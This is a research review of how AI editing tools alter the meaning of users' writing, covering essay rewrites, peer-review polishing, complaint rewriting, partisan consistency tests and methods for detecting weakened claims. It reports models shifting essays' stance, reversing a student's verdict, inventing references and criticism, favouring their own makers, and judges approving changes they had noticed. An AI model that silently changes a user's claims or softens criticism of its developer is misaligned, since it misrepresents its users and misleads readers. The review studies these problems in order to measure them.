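- an expansion with more detail

The students' revisions shifted their essays' embeddings slightly, in various directions. All three models shifted the embeddings further, in mostly the same direction, and into a region that contained none of the human essays.

How far essays moved depended heavily on the request. Without the expert's comments, grammar edits moved essays by 0.04 for Gemini and 0.05 for GPT-5 mini, while "minimal" edits moved them by 0.35 and 0.24. The "minimal" label is misleading because the prompt printed in the paper asks the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length, so the large shift is poor evidence that models ignore a request for small changes.

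Grammar edits moved the text roughly three times as far when the expert's comments were added, as measured with a second embedding model (from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini and from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5 mini). This supports the suspicion that the model was responding to more than grammar when its grammar edit reversed a student's verdict.

Abdulhai and colleagues also measured changes in vocabulary, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word occurs in two texts. It is 0 if the frequencies are identical and, on the usual scale, 1 if the texts share no words. Students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. General revisions by Claude, which changed the essays least of the models, averaged 0.48, and many by GPT-5 mini exceeded 0.7. In general revisions, the models also cut pronouns by 40 to 60% and increased adjectives by 57 to 90%.

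General revisions increased positive emotion words by 37 to 54% and negative ones by 24 to 38%, while the students changed either kind by less than about 5%. The count comes from a word list, so "accident" can add to the negative total even in a sentence about preventing accidents.

### Why a shift in embeddings is not a change of position

An essay's embedding reflects its topic, style and argument. If three models all replace "I" with abstract nouns, they will move the essays' embeddings in a common direction even if every student's conclusion stays the same. Changes in pronouns and adjectives could therefore explain much of the movement that Abdulhai and colleagues interpret as a change in meaning.

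A small movement doesn't show that the edit kept the author's position either. The grammar edit that turned a student's remark about perks and cons into the opposite verdict kept almost the same ideas and construction, so a program that places texts by general similarity could easily put the two versions close together.

The published comparison pools essays for and against the cars. Analysing the two groups separately would help distinguish a change of style, which should move both by about the same amount, from a drift towards approval, which should move the opponents' essays further.

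Reading the essays is more informative, but researchers have done it less systematically. In one draft, a student lists four arguments on each side and concludes that the benefits come to the fore. GPT-5 mini's general revision keeps the benefits, reduces the objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect, and calls deployment "the responsible course". The student's position is still there, but it is stated more strongly. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the models steered essays towards support for self-driving cars, although in the same paper's user trial, heavy reliance on a model made essays more neutral. They support the claim about steering with examples and don't count how many of the 86 essays changed sides.

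### An evaluation with 57 measures

In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion from some of the same essays. Their software applies 57 measures to a text and its rewrite: 14 cover vocabulary, 15 cover sentence structure, 22 cover meaning, 2 cover effect on the reader and 4 cover the parts of an argument. They asked models to improve the self-driving car essays, another set of student essays and some very short arguments. Their detailed results come from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

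Rewrites were generally shorter than the originals, but very short arguments became longer. The model often merged sentences and seldom added or deleted whole ones. Another language model rated most rewrites as more persuasive and coherent, and two human reviewers who didn't know which text was the rewrite preferred it 79% of the time. Average sentiment fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.11 on a scale from −1 to 1. Huber and Niklaus conclude that the texts became more focused without changing in meaning.

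The measures of meaning cannot support that conclusion by themselves. They cover features such as sentiment, fluency and how deeply the points of a text are nested, but none measures whether the author's verdict stays the same. Both versions of the sentence about perks and cons could score similarly on all of them. The researchers provide better evidence by comparing ten rewrites from each collection with their originals. They found no significant changes of substance, but some rewrites contained invented references where the original authors had cited sources.

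The two studies' findings on emotion may be compatible. If a rewrite adds both positive and negative words, as in the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, its average sentiment can stay almost the same. The studies also used different models and prompts, so neither result refutes the other.

In CLEAR, rewrites of the self-driving car essays had 5 to 9 fewer premises on average, while the number of claims barely changed. A premise here is a sentence that gives a reason, so merging two reasons into one sentence would lower the count without losing either reason. Huber and Niklaus think this happened often. If some reasons did disappear, the rewrites would have kept the author's position but lost part of the argument for it.

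### Swapping the party under criticism

None of these experiments shows whether a tool treats different targets of criticism alike. The usual test changes only the target. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind from 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. A model must, for example, argue that each member of a pair is bad. They combined the pairs with different verdicts and phrasings to make 1,000 pairs of requests.

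A model judge then gives two kinds of score. For sentiment consistency, it reads both answers together and looks for differences in how they treat their subjects. For helpfulness consistency, it rates how fully each answer does what the user asked. (Despite the name, this is an average over all answers and doesn't directly measure a gap between the two sides.)

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
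|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, told to be even-handed | 50.8% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after consistency training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The two rows for Claude show why one score is not enough. Anthropic's instruction to be even-handed made Claude's answers more alike but less helpful. A model can treat two parties equally by hedging its criticism of both, and an editing tool that did this would weaken everyone's complaints. Phan and colleagues designed their training to prevent this. It rewards answers that fall between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, but not answers that are balanced and useless.

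The pairs are open to dispute. Two politicians may have done different things, so accurate criticism of one may be harsher than accurate criticism of the other. Some pairs, such as affirmative action and meritocracy, are not obvious counterparts.

To guide the judge, Phan and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of 38 techniques for slanting a text, in seven categories:

- selecting information
- framing and emphasis
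- word choice
- agency and causality
- sourcing
- deflecting criticism
- demanding more proof from one side

Several techniques match the edits to the Harlow complaint.

| Technique | Invented example | What it can weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Euphemism | "performance issues" for "faulty" | Severity |
| Doubtful reporting verb | "the tenants claim" for "the tenants report" | Expressed certainty |
| Uneven hedging | Harlow "may have known", but "has improved its checks" | Expressed certainty |
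| Passive voice | "a faulty heater was sold" | Responsibility attribution |
| Turning verbs into nouns | "the sale of a faulty heater preceded two deaths" | Responsibility attribution |
| Undercutting with "but" | "two tenants died, but Harlow has apologised" | Emphasis |

Undercutting is the hardest of these to catch. "Harlow has apologised, but two tenants died" states the same facts as the version in the table and passes all four tests when compared with it, but it emphasises the deaths instead of the apology.

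Phan and colleagues treat these techniques as biased when a model uses them more for one side than the other. This is more careful than the scale in *Relative Bias* (2025), on which a judge rates a single answer for signs of censorship and gives a worse rating for frequent euphemisms and passives. A writer may have good reasons to use a passive, and one answer can't show whether the model would have used it for the other side too.

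In this test the models write new text, so the results don't show how they edit, but the method is easy to adapt to editing. A researcher could have a tool polish the Harlow complaint many times, then replace "Harlow Heating" with another firm's name and repeat. If the names were hidden from the judge, any consistent difference in how accusatory the edited complaints were would have to come from how the tool treated the two firms. A tool that weakened both complaints equally would pass, so this test for favouritism can't replace a comparison with the source text.

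### Criticism of the model's own developer

No published experiment appears to test whether a model softens a user's criticism of the company that built it. The closest work, *Corporate Loyalty* (2026), examines what models say themselves, not how they rewrite a user's text. It compares how models discuss controversies about their creators and about other companies, and finds that only some companies' models play down controversies about their creators.

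Other results are mixed. In a *Value Leakage* (2026) experiment, models read a post tagged with a company's name and estimated the chance that language models would lead to human-level AI by 2035. An OpenAI tag didn't change the estimates from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and a Google tag slightly lowered the estimate from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a model with no bias in forecasting might still tone down an accusation.

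*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports much stronger favouritism in word-association tasks, where models overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives. When a model was told it was a different model, its preference shifted to match the false identity. An editing test could also assign false identities. If a model softened complaints about whichever company it was told had made it, the cause would be favouritism towards its supposed maker rather than something it had learned about that particular company.

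## Writers and published text: a user trial, peer reviews and editing products

In the rewriting experiments, researchers sent a text to a model and measured the output. Ordinary writers decide how much help to ask for, and they can reject or repair an edit before anyone else reads it. Studies of writers and published text reflect those decisions, but they make it harder to tell which changes came from the model.

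### Writers who could use a model

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people in the United States, all native English speakers, to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 of them to write without a model and 55 to write with GPT-4o mini, which they could use however they liked. The researchers then used the chat logs and the participants' own accounts to sort the 55 into 28 light users, who had the model generate less than 40% of their text, and 27 heavy users. Twelve people refused to let the model write any of their essay.

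Another model, GPT-4o, classified each essay's answer as yes, no or neutral. Heavy users' essays were neutral 68.9% more often than those of people who had no model. That is a relative increase, and the paper's test statistic would fit a rise from roughly 40% of essays to roughly 70%. Heavy users also relied more on statistics and expert opinion, and used about half as many pronouns.

Heavy users rated their essays as less creative, and much less in their own voice, than the control group rated theirs. Yet the two groups were about equally satisfied with their essays and reported struggling about as much with the writing. A company that asked its customers only whether they were satisfied would therefore miss the complaint about voice.

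Participants were randomly assigned access to a model but chose how heavily to use it, so the comparison between heavy users and the control group is not randomized. Someone with no firm view about money might find the essay hard to write, hand most of it to the model, and end up with an essay as neutral as the one they would have written alone. Abdulhai and colleagues sorted people into groups before analysing the results, which prevents researchers from choosing a cut-off to fit them but does not remove this self-selection.

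The fair comparison is between all 55 people who had access and all 45 who did not. If light users wrote neutral essays as often as the control group, the rise of about 30 points among heavy users would shrink to about 14 points across all 55, which would not be statistically significant with 100 people. If undecided people were more likely to become heavy users, the light users would have been less neutral than the control group, and the true effect would be smaller still.

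The trial also has no source texts. Heavy users mostly had the model write for them, and the questionnaires, as the paper describes them, covered attitudes to models and writing but not opinions about money, so there is no way to tell whether a neutral essay misrepresented its author. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, by contrast, AI help made writers seem more extreme and more confident.

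### Whether writers repair the text

Writers could undo unwanted changes if they noticed them. *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested this for style with 81 people, who wrote personal texts such as wedding vows and apology letters. For some tasks, participants wrote alone. For others, they listed the details they wanted, OpenAI's o4-mini turned the list into a draft of about 150 words, and they spent at least two minutes editing the draft to sound like themselves.

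The researchers compared the texts using a style embedding, which gives similar lists of numbers to texts by the same author. Editing moved the drafts more towards the participant's own unassisted style than towards other people's, so participants were adding something personal and not just making the text sound human. But the edited drafts were still much closer to the model's style than to the participants' own. Part of that gap may be because participants wrote their unassisted texts for different tasks from the edited ones.

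The participants did not seem to notice the gap. They rated the edited drafts and the texts they had written alone as equally representative of their style. When asked how they would like to write such texts in future, 58 chose editing a model's draft, 20 chose writing without AI and 3 chose using the draft unedited.

This experiment measured style, so it doesn't show whether writers restore a claim that a model has weakened. Participants did report fixing facts in about 31% of the drafts, and one changed "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call". Another edit reduced "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" to "an amazing man", so at least one draft had praised someone more strongly than the writer wanted.

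A weakened claim is probably harder to spot than a wrong fact, because it is still true. Suppose someone wants to apologise for breaking a friend's vase, and the draft says "I'm so sorry that your vase got broken." That sounds sorry but leaves out who broke the vase. Baumler and colleagues did not test whether writers put such admissions back, though the apology letters would have been good material for it.

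### Higher scores from model-written reviews

Peer reviews are a natural place to look for weakened criticism because their purpose is to judge. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, publishes its reviews, each with a written assessment and a numerical score. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) ran the reviews for the 2026 conference through his company Pangram's AI-text detector, which labelled 15,899 of them as fully AI-generated.

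Abdulhai and colleagues used Pangram's labels to find about 9,000 papers that had one review written entirely by a person and one entirely by a model. Because both reviews in each pair are of the same paper, a difference in scores cannot be explained by model-written reviews going to better papers.

They report in the abstract that papers scored a full point higher in the model-written reviews. The averages in the detailed results are 4.43 and 4.13, a gap of 0.3 points, or about 7%. The smaller figure is more credible because the paper includes the two averages behind it.

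A gap in review scores is weak evidence that models soften criticism, because reviewers enter the score separately from the text. If a reviewer gives a paper 4 and then asks a tool to polish the written part, the score is still 4 however mild the wording becomes. Equal scores would also not show that the criticism had survived.

Emi found that average scores rose with the degree of AI involvement in a review. He reasoned that the averages would have been equal if reviewers had used AI only to reword their own opinions, and concluded that they were leaving the judgement to AI as well as the writing.

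The reviews give some support to that conclusion. A model judge listed the strengths and weaknesses in each review. Human reviews were 58% more likely than model-written ones to criticise a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to praise its clarity, while model-written reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility. If a model gives less weight to clarity, it will score muddled papers higher than a human would, without softening anything.

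But Emi's reasoning assumes that reviewers who use AI would otherwise give the same scores as those who don't. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, which studied reviews for four earlier conferences, estimated that model-written text was more common in reviews whose writers reported low confidence, in reviews submitted close to the deadline, and among reviewers who were less likely to answer authors' rebuttals. A hurried reviewer who is unsure of the subject might be more generous with or without a model. Pairing the reviews by paper does not remove this difference between reviewers.

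The same objection applies to evidence that the effect extends to acceptance decisions. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) compared pairs of similar papers submitted to the 2024 conference, in which only one paper had received an AI-assisted review. That paper's chance of acceptance was 3.1 percentage points higher on average, and 4.9 points higher for borderline papers. The pairs were matched on topic, reviews and scores, but the reviewers may still have differed.

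Detectors can also mislabel polished human reviews as AI-written, which further complicates the comparison. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) had models polish human reviews from 2017 or earlier. On a set polished by newer models with varied prompts, the detector Pangram labelled 3.1% as AI-written and 74.7% as human. Pangram labelled around 20% as AI-written when the prompt did not tell the model to preserve the content, or when it allowed a longer text.

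The "AI" reviews in the ICLR comparison probably include some that a person wrote and a model edited, and the "human" reviews may include many more. Abdulhai and colleagues say that the conference prohibited AI-generated reviews, but ICLR's organisers required reviewers to disclose the use of a model, and according to Emi the rules allowed help with spelling and grammar. Mixing the groups would normally make a real gap look smaller, so detector error is a poor explanation for the higher scores. But the mixing does prevent the ICLR comparison from isolating the effect of editing.

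### When chance decides who may polish

A randomized experiment at another large AI conference, ICML 2026, removes the difference between reviewers. For *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) worked with the organisers to randomly assign some papers and reviewers to one of two policies. One banned any use of language models in reviewing. The other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

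The average score was 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 under the permissive policy, and the acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5 to 7% longer, and the area chairs who supervised the reviewing rated them very slightly better.

Many reviewers broke the rules, which makes the result harder to interpret. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban reported using a model, compared with 91.5% of those under the permissive policy. The difference was much smaller in Pangram's results, which classified 52.2% of reviews under the ban and 37.0% of the others as human-written.

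As a rough calculation, suppose that using a model raised a reviewer's score by 7%, as the ICLR gap might suggest. The permissive policy should then have raised the average score by about 0.16 points using the survey's figures, but only about 0.04 using Pangram's. The actual difference was 0.01, which is hard to reconcile with the first prediction but not very far from the second.

The experiment is still the best evidence that permission to polish does not make reviewers' scores more generous. It does not show whether the wording of their criticism became milder. Kim and colleagues compared scores, decisions, length, quality ratings and how confident reviewers said they were. None of these measures would detect a change from "the main experiment is invalid" to "the main experiment raises some concerns".

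### Reviews that a model only polished

Saha and colleagues used Gemini to compare human reviews with their polished versions and judge whether polishing had added technical information. On 50 pairs, Gemini's answers matched the researchers' agreed answers 88% of the time.

Models sometimes added their own criticism. This happened more often when the request included the paper itself, did not tell the model to preserve the content, or set a word limit above the length of the draft. Models tended to write more to reach the limit.

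In one example, anyone deciding whether to accept a paper from the polished review would think that the reviewer wanted to reject it. In the printed excerpt, the human reviewer says that the paper's few-shot learning results "look good", asks some questions and suggests a practical use for the method. The polished version contains the line "Decision: Reject", along with criticisms that the experimental results do not convincingly show a significant advance and that the choice of one method seems arbitrary.

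This is severe inflation, but the judge was asked to look only for new information in the polished review. If a model had deleted the reviewer's most serious objection, or reduced it to a minor concern, the correct answer to the judge's question would still have been no. These results therefore can't show whether polishing adds criticism more often than it removes or softens it. With little extra work, the same judge could also check what the original contains that the polished version lacks.

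### Converging style and "core content"

Sourati and colleagues (*Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026) reach a more reassuring conclusion, that models keep the core content. The study's size, more than 880,000 texts, makes this claim sound better established than it is.

Most of those texts are stories, local news articles and research abstracts published between 2018 and 2024. The researchers tracked how much the texts varied in complexity, which they measured from vocabulary and sentence structure. The variation fell after the release of ChatGPT, although in the abstracts it had already been falling. This part of the study doesn't pair source texts with rewrites, so it can't show whether any claim changed.

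The conclusion about content comes from a separate experiment on about 10,000 texts. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro, all now outdated, to rewrite texts, for example by polishing them or improving their fluency. The researchers then compared the embeddings of each original and its rewrite. The similarity score was above 0.95 for 87% of the pairs, where 1 is the highest possible score.

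A high score of this kind is weak evidence that a particular claim survived. Adding "might" barely changed the embedding of the short sentence about Alice the administrator, and a single hedge in a long complaint would presumably have even less effect.

Four of the researchers also rated 20 pairs of texts. The average was 2.97 out of 3, where 3 meant that the information differed only in minor ways. But the texts were fiction from a Reddit forum for creative writing, and the raters were not asked separately about certainty or blame. Someone reading for plot might well count the difference between "may have known" and "knew" as minor.

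Other studies find altered meaning partly because they ask narrower questions.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Main result | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourati and colleagues | How similar the embeddings of whole texts are | 87% of pairs above 0.95 | One changed claim in a long text |
| Abdulhai and colleagues (essays) | How far, and in which direction, edits move the embeddings | Models move essays in a common direction | Whether the content or the style moved |
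| Belem and colleagues | How certain each claim sounds | 38 to 64% of paraphrased scientific findings changed | Lost blame or severity |
| Saha and colleagues | Whether the rewrite adds technical content | Loose requests lead to more additions | Deleted or softened criticism |

These results can all be true of the same rewrites. A text that keeps its topic and nearly all its statements will score as very similar to the original, even if the model has made its central claim less certain. If a hundred texts each change slightly in the same direction, each rewrite will look similar to its original, but the collection as a whole will have shifted. "Core content" reasonably describes what the embeddings check, as long as readers don't take it to include the strength of each judgement.

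The published reductions in stylistic variation, 21 to 50%, are only the statistically significant ones. But the complexity of research abstracts varied more after Llama 3 corrected their grammar.

Sourati and colleagues also found that, after rewriting, classifiers that predict personal traits from text were about six percentage points less accurate. They more often misclassified writers as older and Republicans as Democrats. Such changes could matter to someone filing a complaint if the recipient treats people differently according to how they write.

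### Complaints

In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) tested that possibility and came close to testing how models edit complaints. Two models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, rewrote complaints to a US financial regulator in 36 styles, to suit writers of different ages, education levels, locations and social status. The prompts required them to preserve every fact.

Priest had two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, compare 1,440 of GPT-4o mini's rewrites with the originals. The two models listed every factual difference, including changes in responsibility, certainty and negation, and judged whether each could reasonably affect the remedy. One model flagged a change that could do so in 3.3% of the rewrites, and the other in 11.7%.

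The auditors disagreed, so the true rate is uncertain, and the overall figures count weakened and inflated claims together. The definition is also narrow, since it excludes a rewrite that makes a bank sound less at fault if the customer would receive the same remedy.

A second experiment tested whether rewriting complaints in a calmer style weakens their accusations. Priest had GPT-4o mini strengthen some complaints by adding a documented bank error that cost the customer money, and weaken others by presenting the problem as the customer's own mistake or as part of the agreed terms. The model then rewrote them all in standard styles, one of them plain, neutral and polite, with instructions to preserve the strength and certainty of every claim. It also decided what remedy each complaint deserved. The difference in remedies between the strong and weak versions was 96 to 102% as large after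 the rewriting as before.

This is good evidence that a model can make a complaint polite without obscuring who was at fault. But the faults were large and explicit, and the same model did both the rewriting and the deciding. The result doesn't show that a model would keep "knew" rather than soften it. The instructions were also more careful than those of a user who simply asks for a more professional tone.

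Style itself had a small effect. Complaints written in an older, college-educated or higher-status style received slightly more generous remedies, but the rate at which the models awarded money never differed between groups by more than half a percentage point. Decisions on individual complaints were less stable, and two versions of the same complaint in different styles received different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3% of the time. This also happened among rewrites in which neither auditor had found a material change, so polishing a complaint can change its outcome even when the accusation appears intact. Priest attributes most of this instability to factors such as the exact paraphrase, not to a particular social group's style.

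### Commercial editing products

None of the complaint rewrites came from a commercial editing product. Saha and colleagues did use one, Grammarly's proofreader, on 100 human reviews, and accepted every suggestion. Pangram labelled 89 of the edited reviews as human and 11 as mixed, which suggests the edits were light. The researchers did not compare the criticism before and after editing, because they were testing whether Pangram would wrongly label the reviews as AI-written. A light edit can still weaken a claim, as the hedged Harlow rewrite did by changing two or three words.

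Statements from the tools' makers, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Apple's help page, describe how the tools should behave or what they offer, but not how often editing leaves a claim intact.

No published study appears to have put complaints, accusations or critical reviews through Grammarly, Apple's Writing Tools or a similar product and measured how the strength of the accusations changed. Tests of the underlying models can't replace such a study, because a product may add hidden instructions, and its maker can change those instructions or the model at any time. Nobody seems to have shown people a weakened version of their own accusation, without pointing out the change, and recorded whether they would send it.

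## How to test an editing tool for weakened claims

A study of commercial editing products would need a measure that detects when a tool changes "Harlow Heating knew the heater was faulty" to "Harlow Heating may have known the heater was faulty". Most automatic checks that researchers use to confirm that a rewrite keeps the original meaning would miss this change, and some would score it higher than a faithful paraphrase.

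### Similarity scores

The simplest check counts the words that two texts share. The source text above has seven words, the hedged rewrite has nine, and they share six, so the F-score for overlap is 2 × 6 / (7 + 9), or 0.75. "Harlow Heating was aware that the heater had a fault" is as strong an accusation as the source text, but it scores only 0.59 because it has ten words and shares five. A hedge lowers the score less in a longer text, and over the whole fifteen-word Harlow complaint, the hedged version scores 0.88.

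Text embeddings, which are meant to capture meaning, respond strongly to topic. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, 2025) measured how close the embedding model MPNet places three sentences to "Global warming is real", before and after they retrained it.

| What the compared sentence says | MPNet | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| That global warming is a hoax | 0.81 | 0.39 |
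| That it is undoubtedly real | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| That the evidence is too weak to call it real | 0.72 | 0.58 |

MPNet placed the flat denial closest to the original sentence. Truong and colleagues corrected the order by retraining the model to move negated sentences away from the original and keep hedged ones near it. This would not help much with the Harlow edit, because the training treats "knew" and "may have known" as similar.

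Longer sentences make the problem worse. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants, one saying that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. Belem and colleagues likewise found that the median similarity stayed close to 1 when they changed only the certainty of scientific findings.

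Learned metrics use a trained language model to compare texts. The best known, BERTScore, pairs each word with its closest match in the other text, based on the words' meanings in context, and averages the similarities. It would pair "knew" with "known" and match nearly every other word exactly. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" slightly raised a sentence's BERTScore. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) reports that the metric did not adequately penalize a single word that reversed a translation's sentiment, and *This is not correct!* (2023) describes similar failures with negated sentences.

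### Entailment and factual consistency

An entailment model estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. If researchers run it in both directions, it can show whether an edit weakened or strengthened a claim. For example, if a tool changes "knew" to "may have known", the original entails the edited version on the usual reading, but the edited version doesn't entail the original, so the edit weakened the claim.

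A human annotator can reach the same answer by looking for a situation that one text allows and the other excludes. Kaliutau uses this method to catch strengthened claims. For example, if a mineral holds 1.49% water, "roughly 1.5 percent" can be true but "exactly 1.5 percent" is false. To catch weakening, the annotator looks for a situation that only the rewrite allows, which here could be that nobody at Harlow had heard of the fault.

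Language models are less reliable on such questions than their general ability suggests. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) gave 29 models 14,320 prompts about what follows from sentences with words such as "might" and "probably". Most models tended to answer either "yes" or "no" regardless of the inference. A model that tends to answer "yes" will label the two Harlow sentences equivalent, while one that tends to answer "no" will flag a harmless paraphrase as a change in meaning. An overall accuracy figure can hide this bias, so *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023) groups its test pairs by a single feature, such as an adverb of uncertainty that should cancel an entailment.

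Factual-consistency scores, which researchers developed largely for summaries, measure whether a source supports what a summary says. "Knew" supports "may have known", so even a perfectly accurate score would not flag the weakened claim. Swapping the texts helps, because the score then measures whether the rewrite supports everything in the source.

Existing metrics also give lower scores to some rewrites that keep the meaning. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) rephrased statements with a negation that preserved their meaning, for example changing "mistakenly believed" to "did not realize". The metrics MiniCheck and UniEval often gave the new version a lower score. Scores from a third metric, QuestEval, did not meaningfully improve when the researchers corrected real errors. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) found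 the same problem with UniEval, but MiniCheck's scores hardly changed, so a metric's reliability may depend on the texts.

### An early use of entailment

Researchers have used entailment to separate wording from content since at least *ENTRUST* (Chakrabarty, Hidey and Muresan, 2021), which describes a system for making arguments less partisan or frightening. The system was meant to change a phrase's connotation (the feelings it evokes) but not its denotation (what it refers to).

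Researchers took about 300,000 sentences from a Reddit debating forum and had a language model replace emotional words with words that carried other associations. They then trained a second model to turn the altered sentences back into the originals, given a label for the target emotion. For each new argument, this model produced several rewrites, and an entailment model chose the one that scored best against the original. The system changed "soft power" to "military strength" without that last step and to "diplomatic communication" with it.

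Human raters scored each rewrite from 1 to 5 on how well it kept the meaning. The entailment step raised the average from 3.00 to 3.30, and rewrites by human experts scored 3.63. For the frightening arguments, an automatic similarity score wrongly ranked the experts below the system because the experts had changed more words.

An entailment check can miss a weakened claim if it tests only whether the rewrite follows from the source. One of the system's edits changed the "US targeted killing" of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani to "US involvement in the execution". A country that kills a general is involved in his death, so the edit would probably pass such a check, even though the rewrite says only that the United States had some part in the killing. Chakrabarty and colleagues do not say in which direction they ran their check.

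### Splitting and matching claims

A score for a whole text averages the accusation with everything around it, so a better test starts from a list of claims. Fact-checkers already have software that makes such lists, but its rules can exclude statements this test needs. The instructions in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) exclude normative opinions and speculation that the text doesn't attribute to anyone. Software following them would drop "Disgraceful!" from the Harlow complaint and might drop "Harlow may have known" from the hedged rewrite, which would make a weakened accusation look like a deleted one.

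Each claim on the list also has to make sense alone, so "Sold it anyway" needs the seller's name. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) describes a program that restores such names, for instance by replacing "He" with "Albert Einstein" after it splits a sentence in two. The program also checks that every name in the source text appears in the list, because leaving out the name of the accused can reverse a fact-checker's verdict. However, each name only has to appear once, so a list that named Harlow as the seller but not as the killer would pass.

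The next step is to find each claim's counterpart in the rewrite. Tran and colleagues match each claim to its most similar counterpart, even if several claims share the same one. This suits editing because tools often merge sentences, and strict one-to-one matching would report some of the merged claims as missing. But their method has no minimum similarity, so a deleted accusation is still matched to something and given partial credit. For example, the claims about Harlow's sale and Harlow's knowledge would both be matched to "A faulty heater was sold". Annotators should therefore be able to answer "no match". Where the source text is ambiguous, they should record both readings, because *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) reports that existing splitting methods either ignore ambiguity or assume that it can always be resolved.

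Annotators can then score each matched claim separately. Suppose the tool returns this version of the complaint:

> Harlow Heating may have been aware of performance issues when it sold the heater. Two tenants later lost their lives.

| Claim in the source text | Presence | Certainty | Severity | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harlow sold a faulty heater | Kept | Same | Lower | Same |
| Harlow knew of the fault | Kept | Lower | Lower | Same |
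| Harlow killed two tenants | Deaths only | Same | Lower | Lost |
| Harlow's conduct was disgraceful | Missing | – | – | – |

The instructions have to prevent double counting. A hedge about what Harlow knew could count against both certainty and responsibility, because what the firm knew is relevant to whether it meant harm. Here the hedge counts only against certainty, and the responsibility column covers changes in who acted or whether they meant to.

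### Human raters

Raters should not know which text is the source. Showing the two versions in random order without labels is enough for a direct comparison. If raters check the versions against a list of claims taken only from the source, the list can reveal which version is the source, because the source will contain every claim on it. Listing claims from both texts avoids this.

A single question about meaning is too coarse. Bezobrazova's *Meaning Preservation in LLM-Based Simplification of User-Generated Content* uses five questions to check social-media posts that a model has simplified. They cover whether the original is intelligible, whether its core meaning survives, whether cues such as slang and profanity survive, whether the tone, stance or evaluation has changed, and whether the model has added anything. In a sample of 50 pairs, the meaning survived in 24, changed in 13 and was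 uncertain in 13. The instructions prohibited softening the emotion, but the model changed "Fuck my life" to "I'm really upset right now."

Bezobrazova also compared these answers with an automatic emotion label. The label stayed the same in 33 pairs, but the meaning was clearly preserved in only 17 of those. But her questions count any shift of tone as a change of meaning, so researchers who want to separate the two would need to split the fourth question.

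Raters find it harder to agree that a claim's certainty is unchanged than that it has changed. Three members of Belem's team labelled 150 pairs of scientific findings. Their agreement (kappa) was about 0.74 for pairs with a deliberate change in certainty and 0.22 for pairs meant to be equal. Several people should therefore rate each pair, and the published data should include every rating, because a summary can record an even split between "weaker" and "unchanged" the same way as a unanimous "unchanged".

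Belem and colleagues admitted only raters who chose the majority answer on at least four of five practice items. This screening removes careless raters, but it can also remove careful ones who read hedges differently from most people, which would make the remaining raters agree with each other more than the public does.

### Model judges and planted changes

Human ratings are expensive, so a large study will probably use a model judge for most pairs. The judge should compare the original and the rewrite together, once in each order. When Belem and colleagues had a small model score the certainty of each text separately, the typical difference in score between a finding and its deliberately altered version was about zero.

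To show what a judge misses, a test must include pairs with a known change. These changes must be as subtle as real edits, because good results on easy pairs don't show that a judge will catch subtle changes. Kaliutau gave the judges two easy controls alongside each planted change: a copy of the passage with only a heading added, which they should accept, and an outright denial of the passage, which they should reject. The judges accepted 909 of the 924 copies with headings and rejected every denial. Yet one judge, Gemma 4 31B, approved 34 of 76 planted changes even when nothing else in the passage had changed.

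A test also needs pairs that should pass, including thorough paraphrases that keep every claim. Kaliutau had none of these, so his results don't show how many good rewrites his checklist would reject. Making a judge more sensitive can also make it see differences where there are none. When Belem and colleagues had their judge reason step by step, it caught 11 more of the 100 planted decreases in certainty and 11 more of the 100 increases, but it recognised only 62 of 100 equal pairs as ties, down from 73.

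Some judges identify a change but still approve it. DeepSeek V4 Flash described one edit as a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift" and passed the rewrite. Having the judge report each change, and using a fixed rule to decide which changes matter, would prevent this.

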